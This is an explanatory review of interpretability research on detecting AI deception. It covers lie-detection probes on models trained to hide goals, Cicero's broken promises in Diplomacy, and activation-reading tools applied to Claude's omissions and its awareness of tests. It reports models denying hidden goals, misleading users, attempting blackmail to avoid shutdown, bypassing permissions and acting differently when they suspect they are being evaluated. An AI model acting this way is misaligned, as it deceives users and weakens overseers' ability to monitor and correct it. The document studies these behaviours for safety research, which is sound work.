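| Promotes itself | 90.4% | 17% | 95.9% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 83.0% | 25% | 87.6% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 80.6% | 48% | 92.7% |
| Does badly at maths in English | 62.6% | 5% | 92.7% |

The Bird Labs result is therefore the best case. For the median organism, the probe caught only about 40 per cent of the lies at this cut-off. The experimenters also asked the models "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities they gave to "Yes" and "No". This simpler method did about as well overall, with a median AUC of 91.3 per cent against 90.8 for the probe. The models' next-word probabilities after a follow-up question therefore contained much of the information that the models concealed in their denials.

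Hollinsworth and colleagues also used a version of the hint experiment to test beliefs identified by neutral answers. They kept questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, and used a note about the answer key as the hint. When the note changed the model's answer, they asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and filled in "Yes" as its reply. In all but the smallest models, the axial probe usually separated these false replies from cases in which "Yes" was true. The probes also did well at the study's other task, monitoring AI agents for sabotage.

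### Why earlier detectors failed on these models

Seven of the eight organisms come from Cooney and colleagues, who had tested other detectors on them and on versions built from Qwen3.5-27B. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it clears. A detector that flags nothing scores 50 per cent.

One detector, a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, was trained on activations recorded under instructions to be honest or deceptive. Its balanced accuracy fell from 85 per cent when the model was prompted to lie to 52 per cent on the organisms. A classifier based on the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions fell from 85 to 50 per cent, and a new probe applied to the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 81 to 65 per cent.

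The first probe still had an AUC of 75 per cent on the organisms, so it often ranked lies above honest answers, but the cut-off that had worked for other text was wrong for them. Cut-offs had also been a problem in earlier work, where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at 1 per cent false positives. Cooney and colleagues found that correcting a discrepancy in the released calibration code reduced this to 73.2 per cent.

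To find out why the new probe did worse on the organisms, Cooney and colleagues gave the original model the same secret about the user's gender in a prompt, instead of fine-tuning the model on it. The probe's balanced accuracy was then 85 per cent, which suggests that the fine-tuning caused the drop. The other two detectors did badly even on the prompted model, so they seem to have had trouble with this kind of lie in general.

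Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their axial probe with the best of these earlier probes on the seven shared organisms. The median AUC rose from 75 to 94 per cent, although the axial probe was slightly worse on the maths organism. In this comparison, the axial probe's input also included the written reasoning, which stated the hidden goal. Simple probes trained on the same data, each reading one token at one of the four deeper layers, had median AUCs between 74 and 86 per cent. Reading more layers and tokens therefore accounts for much of the improvement, but other differences between the studies, including the training data, may explain the rest.

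### What a trained-in goal leaves unproved

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they already know are lies, so they need another way to tell what the model believes. Both studies used the model's chain of thought, keeping only lies in which it mentioned the hidden goal before the reply denied it. The probe didn't need to see that reasoning, but all the lies in the test came from models that wrote the goal down. The results therefore don't show how well the probe would detect a belief that a model never puts into words.

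The written reasoning is itself a product of training. Before denying that it knew the user's gender, one organism wrote that it knew the user was female, then listed rules for when to think about this and when to deny it. It may believe that the user is a woman, or it may have learned to recite and follow instructions without believing them. Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of belief in tasks outside the training data, such as the French translation. Their two organisms behaved as trained in 60 and 78 per cent of these cases. We wouldn't expect 100 per cent, because the models did not have to mention gender in every answer, but the result is also consistent with a belief that is active only in some contexts.

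The probe's failure on the maths organism is hard to interpret. It caught only 5 per cent of the organism's lies, and a more elaborate tool for reading activations also did worst on this organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model didn't fully believe it had the goal when asked without any lead-up. The probe's AUC rose from 63 to 93 per cent when the conversation already contained an example of the model getting a maths question wrong, which fits their explanation.

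But the example also put evidence of the hidden behaviour into the transcript. This made the denial more like a contextual falsehood, which is what the probe had learned to detect, so the AUC might have risen even if the model's belief hadn't changed. Researchers would also be reasoning in a circle if they treated every detection as proof of a belief and every miss as proof that there was none. They need evidence of the model's belief that doesn't come from the probe or a similar tool.

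Finally, a model that came to lie through ordinary training might represent its lies differently from one that researchers trained to keep a secret. These organisms also weren't trained to evade the probes. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the detectors they tested can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, though they might be useful alongside other evidence. The FIBS probe is considerably better, but its results on most of the organisms are still well short of what such claims would require.

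### Cicero's broken promises

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online league, where it ranked in the top 10 per cent of people who played more than one game. Its developers wanted it to be honest, partly because skilled players gain more from lasting alliances than from tricks, as Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* explains.

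*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how this was supposed to work. One part of Cicero planned moves, and a language model turned the plan into messages. The plan, or "intent", listed Cicero's planned moves and the predicted moves of the player it was talking to. Cicero wrote each message to fit its current plan, recalculated the plan whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version at the end of the turn.

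In a later survey, Park and colleagues accused Cicero of premeditated deception. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack the North Sea, promised England to help defend the same area, and then told Germany to go ahead. They argued that Cicero could not simply have changed its mind, because it had arranged the betrayal before making the promise.

Cicero's developers disagreed, speaking about such cases in general. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis as saying that every message matched what Cicero planned at that moment, but "sometimes it changes its mind". Andrew Goff, answering questions through the MetaAI_Official account, said the team could see from the program's internals that it meant its messages when it sent them.

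The order of the messages can't settle this, because Cicero might have changed its plan twice. A record of its plans could. The table shows what we would expect to find for each explanation:

| Cicero's message | Plan on record if it lied | Plan on record if it changed its mind |
|---|---|---|
| To Germany, arranging the attack | Help Germany | Help Germany |
| To England, promising support | Help Germany | Support England |
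| To Germany, saying to go ahead | Help Germany | Help Germany |

The second row is the crucial one. The messages and final moves are the same in both cases, as in the identical-statement argument, but here the program's internals differ in a way that someone could have looked up.

The record might also show that a message contradicted the plan by accident, which would make it neither a lie nor a change of mind. When people rated a sample of messages from Cicero's language model, they found about 93 per cent consistent with the plan. The record would be less useful for promises about later turns, because Cicero's planner chose only its moves for the current turn. A separate model that imitated human players filled in the later moves.

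*We need to talk about Cicero* concedes that the program may technically have changed its mind after each message, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception. It argues that an intention has to be reasonably stable, and that England was misled whatever the plan said. This is a fair point about promises, because when we promise to support someone, we imply that we will still mean it in five minutes. An investigator could test this by restarting Cicero many times from the moment of the promise. If it nearly always went on to betray England, the promise was worthless when Cicero made it, even if it matched the plan. That would show that England should not have trusted Cicero, but not that Cicero had knowingly said something false.

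*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) compared what players said with the moves they then made. It found Cicero less deceptive than the human players, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). This comparison is a useful measure of how much other players could rely on what a player said, but it can't by itself distinguish a lie from a change of plan.

Cicero is unusually easy to investigate in this way because it calculated its plans as explicit lists of moves. A language model has no such list, so an investigator who wants to know what it planned when it made a promise has to work this out from its written reasoning, its behaviour elsewhere or its activations.

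## Putting internal states into words

Two methods that Anthropic researchers published in 2026 turn a language model's activations into text. A natural-language autoencoder writes several paragraphs about an activation, and the Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of words. Unlike a probe, neither method requires an investigator to decide in advance what to look for, so they can turn up something the investigator hadn't thought of.

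### Natural-language autoencoders

An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, the compressed version is English text. They start with two copies of the model under study. One becomes the verbaliser, which receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The other becomes the reconstructor, which predicts the activation from this description alone.

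An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never met an activation in the place of a word. The experimenters therefore begin with a warm-up. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what it imagines a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. The two copies then train on these summaries and the matching activations. After the warm-up, the main training reduces the reconstruction error:

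loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to a length of 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The expression ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like those that led to good reconstructions.

To judge the result, the experimenters compare the loss with the error they would get by always guessing the average activation:

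fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − average activation‖²)

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.80 and the autoencoder gave 0.24, the fraction would be 1 − 0.24/0.80, or 0.7. In practice it was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm-up and 0.6 to 0.8 after training. The descriptions also became more informative in tests where the experimenters knew what an activation should contain, such as the user's occupation. Some of the gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

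The descriptions helped researchers find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

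### Why a false description can give a good reconstruction

The loss only compares one activation with another, so a description can be useful to the reconstructor without being true.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor could develop a private code. In early runs without the warm-up, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To check the finished autoencoders for such a code, the experimenters paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the descriptions carry most of their information in their ordinary meaning.

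A wrong detail can also convey the right theme. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser claimed that the text mentioned a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, when it did not. Given this name, a reconstructor will probably produce an activation suited to Korean court history, which is nearly right, so training would do little to remove the error.

Another risk is that the verbaliser, being a full language model, can make its own inferences. If an activation suggests a story about a threatened AI, the verbaliser might add what an AI in such a story would be thinking. A linear probe is too simple to do this.

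To find out how often the descriptions were wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about that text. They found false claims at a substantial rate, though most were at least related to the subject. Their findings suggest some rules of thumb:

| Finding | How to read a description |
|---|---|
| Claims about the theme were right more often than names or quotations | Rely on the theme before the details |
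| Claims that recurred across the last ten tokens were more likely to be true | Look for repetition at neighbouring tokens |
| Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one | Treat this as weak evidence about any single claim |
| The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training | Don't assume that a better reconstruction means fewer false claims |

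Repetition of a claim across neighbouring activations is limited evidence that it is true, because those activations come from almost the same text and may cause the verbaliser to make the same mistake. A bigger problem is that the experimenters could check only claims about the input. Rereading the prompt can't confirm a claim about the model's internal state, such as "the model suspects a trick", and such claims may be wrong more often or in different ways.

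An intervention can test such a claim indirectly. In the rhyme experiment, the edit might merely have promoted the word "mouse". Another experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The experimenters then steered the model in the same way as before, replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the description of one token. This made the model give odd numbers more often, with a larger effect than steering with a random vector.

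Since neither "reward" nor "penalty" is a number, the edit can't have worked just by promoting a word it contained. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the experimenters could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads an activation by its likely effect on the model's words. Suppose we change an activation very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention can carry it to later positions, so it alters the scores for the next word and for words further on. The lens uses the average of these effects:

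J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer at the same position or a later one. The expression on the right is a Jacobian, a table that shows how much each number in the final vector changes for a tiny change in each number of the earlier one. The researchers average these tables over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives one table for each layer. They then read an activation as follows:

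lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Multiplying by J_ℓ translates the activation into the format of the last layer. The function "norm" rescales it, and W_U is the unembedding matrix.

The study describes the highest-ranked words as those the model is "poised" to say, meaning that the activation tends to make the model say them across many contexts, although it may never say them in this one. In a version of the injected-thought experiment, the researchers added the direction for "lightning" while the model read the user's message. The model named lightning when it reported the thought, but did not write the word earlier in its reply.

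An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle layer, as though every layer used the same format. Suppose a stream has two numbers. In the last layer, (1, 0) stands for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "spider", but a middle layer stores "spider" as (1, 0) and later layers swap the two numbers. Given the activation (3, 0) from the middle layer, the logit lens scores "Paris" 3 and "spider" 0. The Jacobian lens swaps the numbers first, gets (0, 3) and correctly ranks "spider" first.

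In real models, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. The Jacobian lens is more informative in earlier layers, although its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reviewed the method for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. He attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to its inclusion of later words.

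#### What a list of words leaves out

The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", text planted in a model's input to manipulate the model, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. The list also doesn't show how the concepts are related. If "fake" appears, the model may be representing something in the prompt as fake, or it may be about to fake something itself.

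Words read from a model's internal states can easily mislead, as in a case where Opus 4.6 misreported a calculator's output. The experimenters had rigged the calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model told the user 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In a case of this kind, the lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result had come back, so the word can't have referred to a plan to hide that result. The researchers attribute it to the system prompt, which had said that the user would not see the tool calls. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

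The absence of a word from the lens's output is also weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding information. Dehaene and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while a model read a Spanish passage. The model then said that the passage was in French but continued it in Spanish, so it evidently had information about the language that the replacement had not affected. A well-practised form of deception might also bypass the states that the lens reads.

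These states account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, but they strongly affect what the model reports. When researchers asked a model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then exchanged this part of its representation for another item's, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Exchanging the rest of the representation had this effect in only 5 per cent. The fraction of variance explained is therefore a poor guide to importance. An autoencoder could explain 80 per cent of the variance and still miss most of what the model was ready to report.

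Nanda and two junior researchers built a Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced several of the main findings, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks this may be due to their errors or to the weaker model. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and to produce many false positives. Some of the noise may be avoidable. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found that certain positions corrupt the average, and that a version of the lens that mostly discards them shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they describe this work as preliminary.

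### Search results that looked planted

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes a conversation between an early version of the model and an automated auditor, which played both the user and the search tool. The system prompt said that the user would not see the search results. The user asked what Claude was most curious about, and Claude searched for news of interpretability research. The auditor returned invented reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. Claude then wrote a cheerful summary of progress in the field that began "looking at recent developments" and left out the reports.

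The transcript alone leaves open whether Claude was protecting Anthropic's reputation or thought the reports were false. The internal readings favour the second explanation. At a position inside the invented reports, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". A sparse autoencoder feature for prompt injections was active on the reports, and another for ignoring prompt injections was active just before the reply.

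Neither discussion of the case includes an intervention. The readings are good evidence that the model represented the reports as planted, but they don't show that this caused the model to omit them. To test that, researchers could remove the directions for "fake" and "injection" and see whether the model then mentioned the reports. They could also run a purely behavioural test by planting equally suspicious *good* news about Anthropic. If the model passed that on to the user, suspicion could not be the whole explanation.

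Anthropic thinks the likely cause was training that taught the model to ignore suspicious tool outputs. It found the same pattern of features in other training transcripts, which supports this explanation. In one, which contained no bad news about Anthropic to hide, the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals.

The researchers also had the model continue the transcript in other voices. In the user's voice, it wrote that someone had injected the search results to test the assistant. This supports the same explanation without using any activations, though the model may have inferred that explanation only when it reread the conversation.

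Anthropic also concludes that the model internally regarded its silence as concealment. This rests partly on a feature that researchers had labelled "holding back one's true thoughts". The feature might respond to something broader than concealment, just as a feature for fraud or deception elsewhere in the system card was also active when the model played a role in harmless customer-service training. We can tell that the reply was misleading without relying on this feature, because "Looking at recent developments" falsely implied that Claude was reporting what it had found.

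### Suspecting a test without saying so

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model works as an email assistant and learns that a member of staff is about to shut it down. It also learns that this person is having an affair. The experimenters want to know whether it will resort to blackmail. They have examined two models in this scenario with the new tools:

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.6, one transcript | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 180 runs |
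|---|---|---|
| What the model wrote | Declined to blackmail and never mentioned a test | Never attempted blackmail; called the scenario a test in 71% of runs |
| What the tool read | Autoencoder: the scenario felt "constructed" to manipulate the model | Lens: "fake" and "fictional", early in the prompt |
| What an intervention did | None reported for this transcript | With the test-related directions removed, blackmail attempts rose to 13 (7%) and mentions of a test fell to 3% |

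The Opus transcript is the clearer example of unverbalised awareness, but the intervention was on Sonnet, which usually verbalised its suspicion. The intervention therefore supports the claim that awareness of a test can restrain a model, but it is weaker evidence that unverbalised awareness can.

The researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The rise in blackmail is unlikely to be chance, since the unedited model made no attempts in 180 runs, which would normally mean a rate below about 1.7 per cent. But Nanda points out that the edit may have worked partly by stopping the model from *writing* such words. A model that has written "this is a test" will probably behave as though it is being tested, whatever its earlier activations contained. He still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted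 blackmail, even in the runs where it didn't mention a test. Forbidding the same words in the output without changing the activations would be a useful comparison. If blackmail rose just as much, the change in what the model wrote would explain the result.

Removing directions can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to evaluation awareness, so Anthropic steered Opus 4.5 against random features as well as against awareness. In its automated audits, steering against awareness modestly increased misbehaviour, but steering against random features had a similar, weaker effect. In the blackmail test, some of the awareness vectors slightly increased misbehaviour and the random ones did not. Tests of research sabotage and of framing someone for a crime showed no change. These results suggest that awareness had at most a modest effect on Opus 4.5's behaviour.

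The readings from Sonnet also included "leverage", "threatening" and "blackmail" (split into fragments) before the model had written anything. The unedited model never attempted blackmail, so these words are better evidence that it recognised the opportunity than that it planned to take it. With the test-related directions removed, it still declined in 93 per cent of runs, usually on ethical grounds.

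### Checking a reading when nobody knows the truth

Nobody can look up whether a model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether the readings changed to match. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's replies, had the autoencoder describe the activation at each, and had a grader model check each description for awareness of being tested. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader flagged at least one description. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent.

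| Check on Opus 4.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | The autoencoder flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions (4%). It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test |
| Steer the model towards or away from "this is a test" | Readings rose and fell as predicted on all six tests |
| Rewrite test prompts to resemble real requests | Readings were equal or lower on all 11 tests, though several differences were within sampling error |

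We would expect all three results if the readings track the model's belief, but each has another possible explanation. Tests and real requests differ in wording, so the autoencoder might be responding to text that looks like a benchmark, whatever the model believes. Both of the flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing tests. Rewriting the prompts also changes their wording, so the same explanation could apply. Steering avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same, but the experimenters added the "test" vector to the same activations that the autoencoder then described. We would expect those descriptions to mention tests, and the result doesn't show how well the tool detects a suspicion that arises naturally.

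The percentages also depend on the number of tokens. If the grader wrongly flags 1 description in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 descriptions is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. If it wrongly flags 1 in 100, the chance is 39 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the choice of 50 is arbitrary. They recommend using the figures only to compare one condition with another, because a reading of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20 per cent probability to a test.

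The autoencoder can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the autoencoder detected it. One reason is that only 50 tokens were sampled from a reply that runs to thousands. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that a model took the situation to be real.

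Another check is to compare the two tools. The lens study calculated a score from how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" appeared, relative to 100 unrelated words. The autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6. The lens score was usually higher at a flagged position than at one sampled from the rest (AUC 0.853). It also responded as expected to steering and to more realistic prompts. This agreement is reassuring, but both tools read the same model's activations and may share some errors. Nanda says that if the lens picked up awareness that was absent from a model's output, he would become moderately more confident that the awareness was real.

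A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question lets the model reconsider the whole conversation and reach a conclusion it hadn't reached at the time. A deceptive model might also lie. They speculate that the verbaliser has an advantage because it receives only one activation, which gives it less to draw new conclusions from.

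### Explaining a real incident

Anthropic has also investigated the causes of unwanted behaviour outside its tests. Its *Alignment* page lists one such investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation drove its decisions.

A claim about the situation is a behavioural explanation. Investigators can test it by changing the instructions or a tool's reply and rerunning the model many times from just before it acted. A claim about what the model was thinking is harder to support. Suppose investigators concluded that a model had mistaken a real computer system for a simulated one. The model might have written this in its reasoning, but that could be a rationalisation. The lens might show "simulation", but the model could have considered the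 idea and rejected it, or just read the word in its instructions.

The conclusion would be much stronger if the readings appeared before the action and were absent from similar sessions in which the model had clear evidence that the system was real. The best evidence would come from removing the model's representation that the system was simulated. If the model acted because it thought this, removing the representation should make it stop more often, while removing unrelated ones should not.

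A real incident happens only once, and its record may be incomplete. If investigators have the weights and the full text, they can run the same tokens through the model again and recover essentially the same activations. But they have thousands of positions and many layers to choose from, and some will probably show a suggestive word by chance. Outsiders can't repeat the readings, because Claude's weights are not public. This matters most when the conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, such as that the model made an innocent mistake. An assessment should therefore state which positions the investigators read, how they chose them and what readings the other positions gave.

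## Whether internal evidence adds to reading the transcript

An investigator who finds "fake" or "simulation" in a model's activations learns something new only if the transcript had not already suggested it. Measuring what a white-box tool adds therefore requires comparing an investigator who has the tool with one who has only the transcript. Several recent studies make this comparison, and their results at first seem to conflict.

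### Predicting the effect of an edit

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a direct comparison. Their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), first collects unexpected behaviour and looks for its causes:

1. Sample 30 replies to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the replies and pick out unexpected behaviour.
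3. Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, samples new replies and measures how far the rate of the behaviour changes.
4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One investigation concerned the coding error mentioned earlier. Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which picks a whole number from 0 up to, but not including, max, and then adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually put the range at 2 to 9. The agent tried these edits, among others:

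| Edit to the prompt | Wrong descriptions (approximate) |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the two parameters do | 73% |

The two names together seem to have misled Gemma by suggesting the limits of a range. The rest of the script made no clear difference. The comment didn't either, since a 14-point drop is within sampling error for 30 replies.

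Karvonen and colleagues don't treat these explanations as established, because the agent may have missed a cause, so they test the tools only on the measured results. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15, and they leave out the cases in between. The false claims are plausible, because the agent chose to test each of those edits.

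A predictor model then read a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations. The tools were a natural-language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives each predictor's AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

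| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini a considerably worse predictor. The tools also did not help on a second target model, with more calls per claim, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

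#### Why the tools did not help

The tools changed Opus 4.8's yes-or-no answer on between 8 and 16 per cent of claims, but they introduced about as many mistakes as they corrected.

In one case where the autoencoder's descriptions helped, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't. The predictor was right that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not change its recommendation.

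In another case, the tool made the prediction worse. Gemma had looked up a streaming channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, because it copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. With the transcript alone, it had leaned towards the right answer.

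Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. A judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUC by 0.001.

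When the tools showed no sign of a connection, the predictor tended to predict that there was none. With the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones.

Karvonen and colleagues did not test every white-box method. They left out circuits, and they excluded steering and activation patching because a predictor that could intervene would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Nobody knows the best possible score, since some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them.

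Anyone who can sample from the model can answer these questions by running the edit, without a tool. Karvonen and colleagues use them as a substitute for questions whose answers no one can check, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model. A tool might do better on those uncheckable questions, but its failure on the simpler ones is a bad sign.

#### Suggesting a cause

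White-box tools might still help investigators think of causes they would not otherwise consider. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had pointed to a cause, including the Russian replies to English prompts. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 and asked for five hypotheses. Both models' training had ended before the autoencoder study appeared.

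In every case, both models named the cause among their first three hypotheses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.1 included the faulty training data behind the Russian replies in its first three hypotheses every time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced the details they included. Even so, these examples are weaker evidence for the autoencoder than they first appear, because an investigator could have reached the same short list without it.

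### The counterfactual hidden in a reading

Developers sometimes use activation readings to explain why a model misbehaved. Karvonen and colleagues quote a system card's claim that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This sounds like a report of what the model believed, but it also suggests something about what the model would have done otherwise:

1. The reading indicates that the model represented the bypass as legitimate when it carried it out.
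2. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it represented the bypass as illegitimate.
3. Whether it would have held back is a question about a situation that did not occur.
4. The reading comes only from the situation that did occur, so it can't answer that question by itself.

Two models could produce the same reading even if one would stop on learning that the bypass was forbidden and the other would carry on. To tell them apart, investigators could forbid the bypass in the prompt and run the model again. But this edit might work whatever the model had believed, which was also the weakness of the emphatic order in the shutdown experiment. Changing the model's representation of the bypass would be more direct, if investigators could do it without disturbing anything else. Karvonen and colleagues recommend such interventions but acknowledge that a clean one is often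 hard to design.

Investigators often take readings of a model's internal states after it has acted, and a representation of having deceived someone may be very different from an intention to deceive. Most case studies in system cards also don't report what a careful reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so we can't tell how much the internal readings added.

Some readings of a model's internal states are useful even without evidence of what the model would have done had those states been different. For example, if a model represents its own code as concealing misbehaviour, its developers would want to know, even if this representation did not cause the misbehaviour.

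### Training a model to predict its own responses

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to answer the same kind of question about themselves. They gave Qwen3-8B about 37,000 claims about its own replies, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B about 40,000, each with the correct yes-or-no answer. On new claims, both models did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the transcript, with AUCs within 0.03 of its AUC. This held even for prompts from automated safety tests, which were not part of the training.

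The training also helped with planted hints, although it had included none. When a hint had changed the large model's answer to a general-knowledge question, the model recognised this in 45 per cent of cases, up from 19 per cent before training. When the user's stated opinion had changed its verdict on a moral dilemma, the model recognised this in only 11 per cent of cases, up from none.

A model might learn to predict its own behaviour by examining its own states or just by learning how it tends to behave. Karvonen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in the narrower hint setting. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the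 results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or it may take more training data to appear on varied tasks.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which misled stronger models.

### When a model gives no explanation or a false one

*Pando* tests whether white-box tools add anything to what we learn by asking the model for its reasons. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input listed ten facts, but a rule used only one to four of them. Under one rule, the model answers "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and a risk score is above 70.

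A third of the models learned to give the true reason for each decision, and a third received no training in giving reasons. The rest learned to give a false reason based on facts that their rule ignored. An agent saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, worked out a rule from them and used it to predict 90 more decisions. Some agents also received the model's explanations or the output of a white-box tool:

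| Extra information | True explanations | No explanation training | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

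Gradients measure how much the scores for "yes" and "no" would change if each part of the input changed very slightly. Relevance patching is a related but more elaborate method. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked best. When they were false or missing, the two gradient-based methods added 3 to 5 points, and the other tools gave no reliable improvement.

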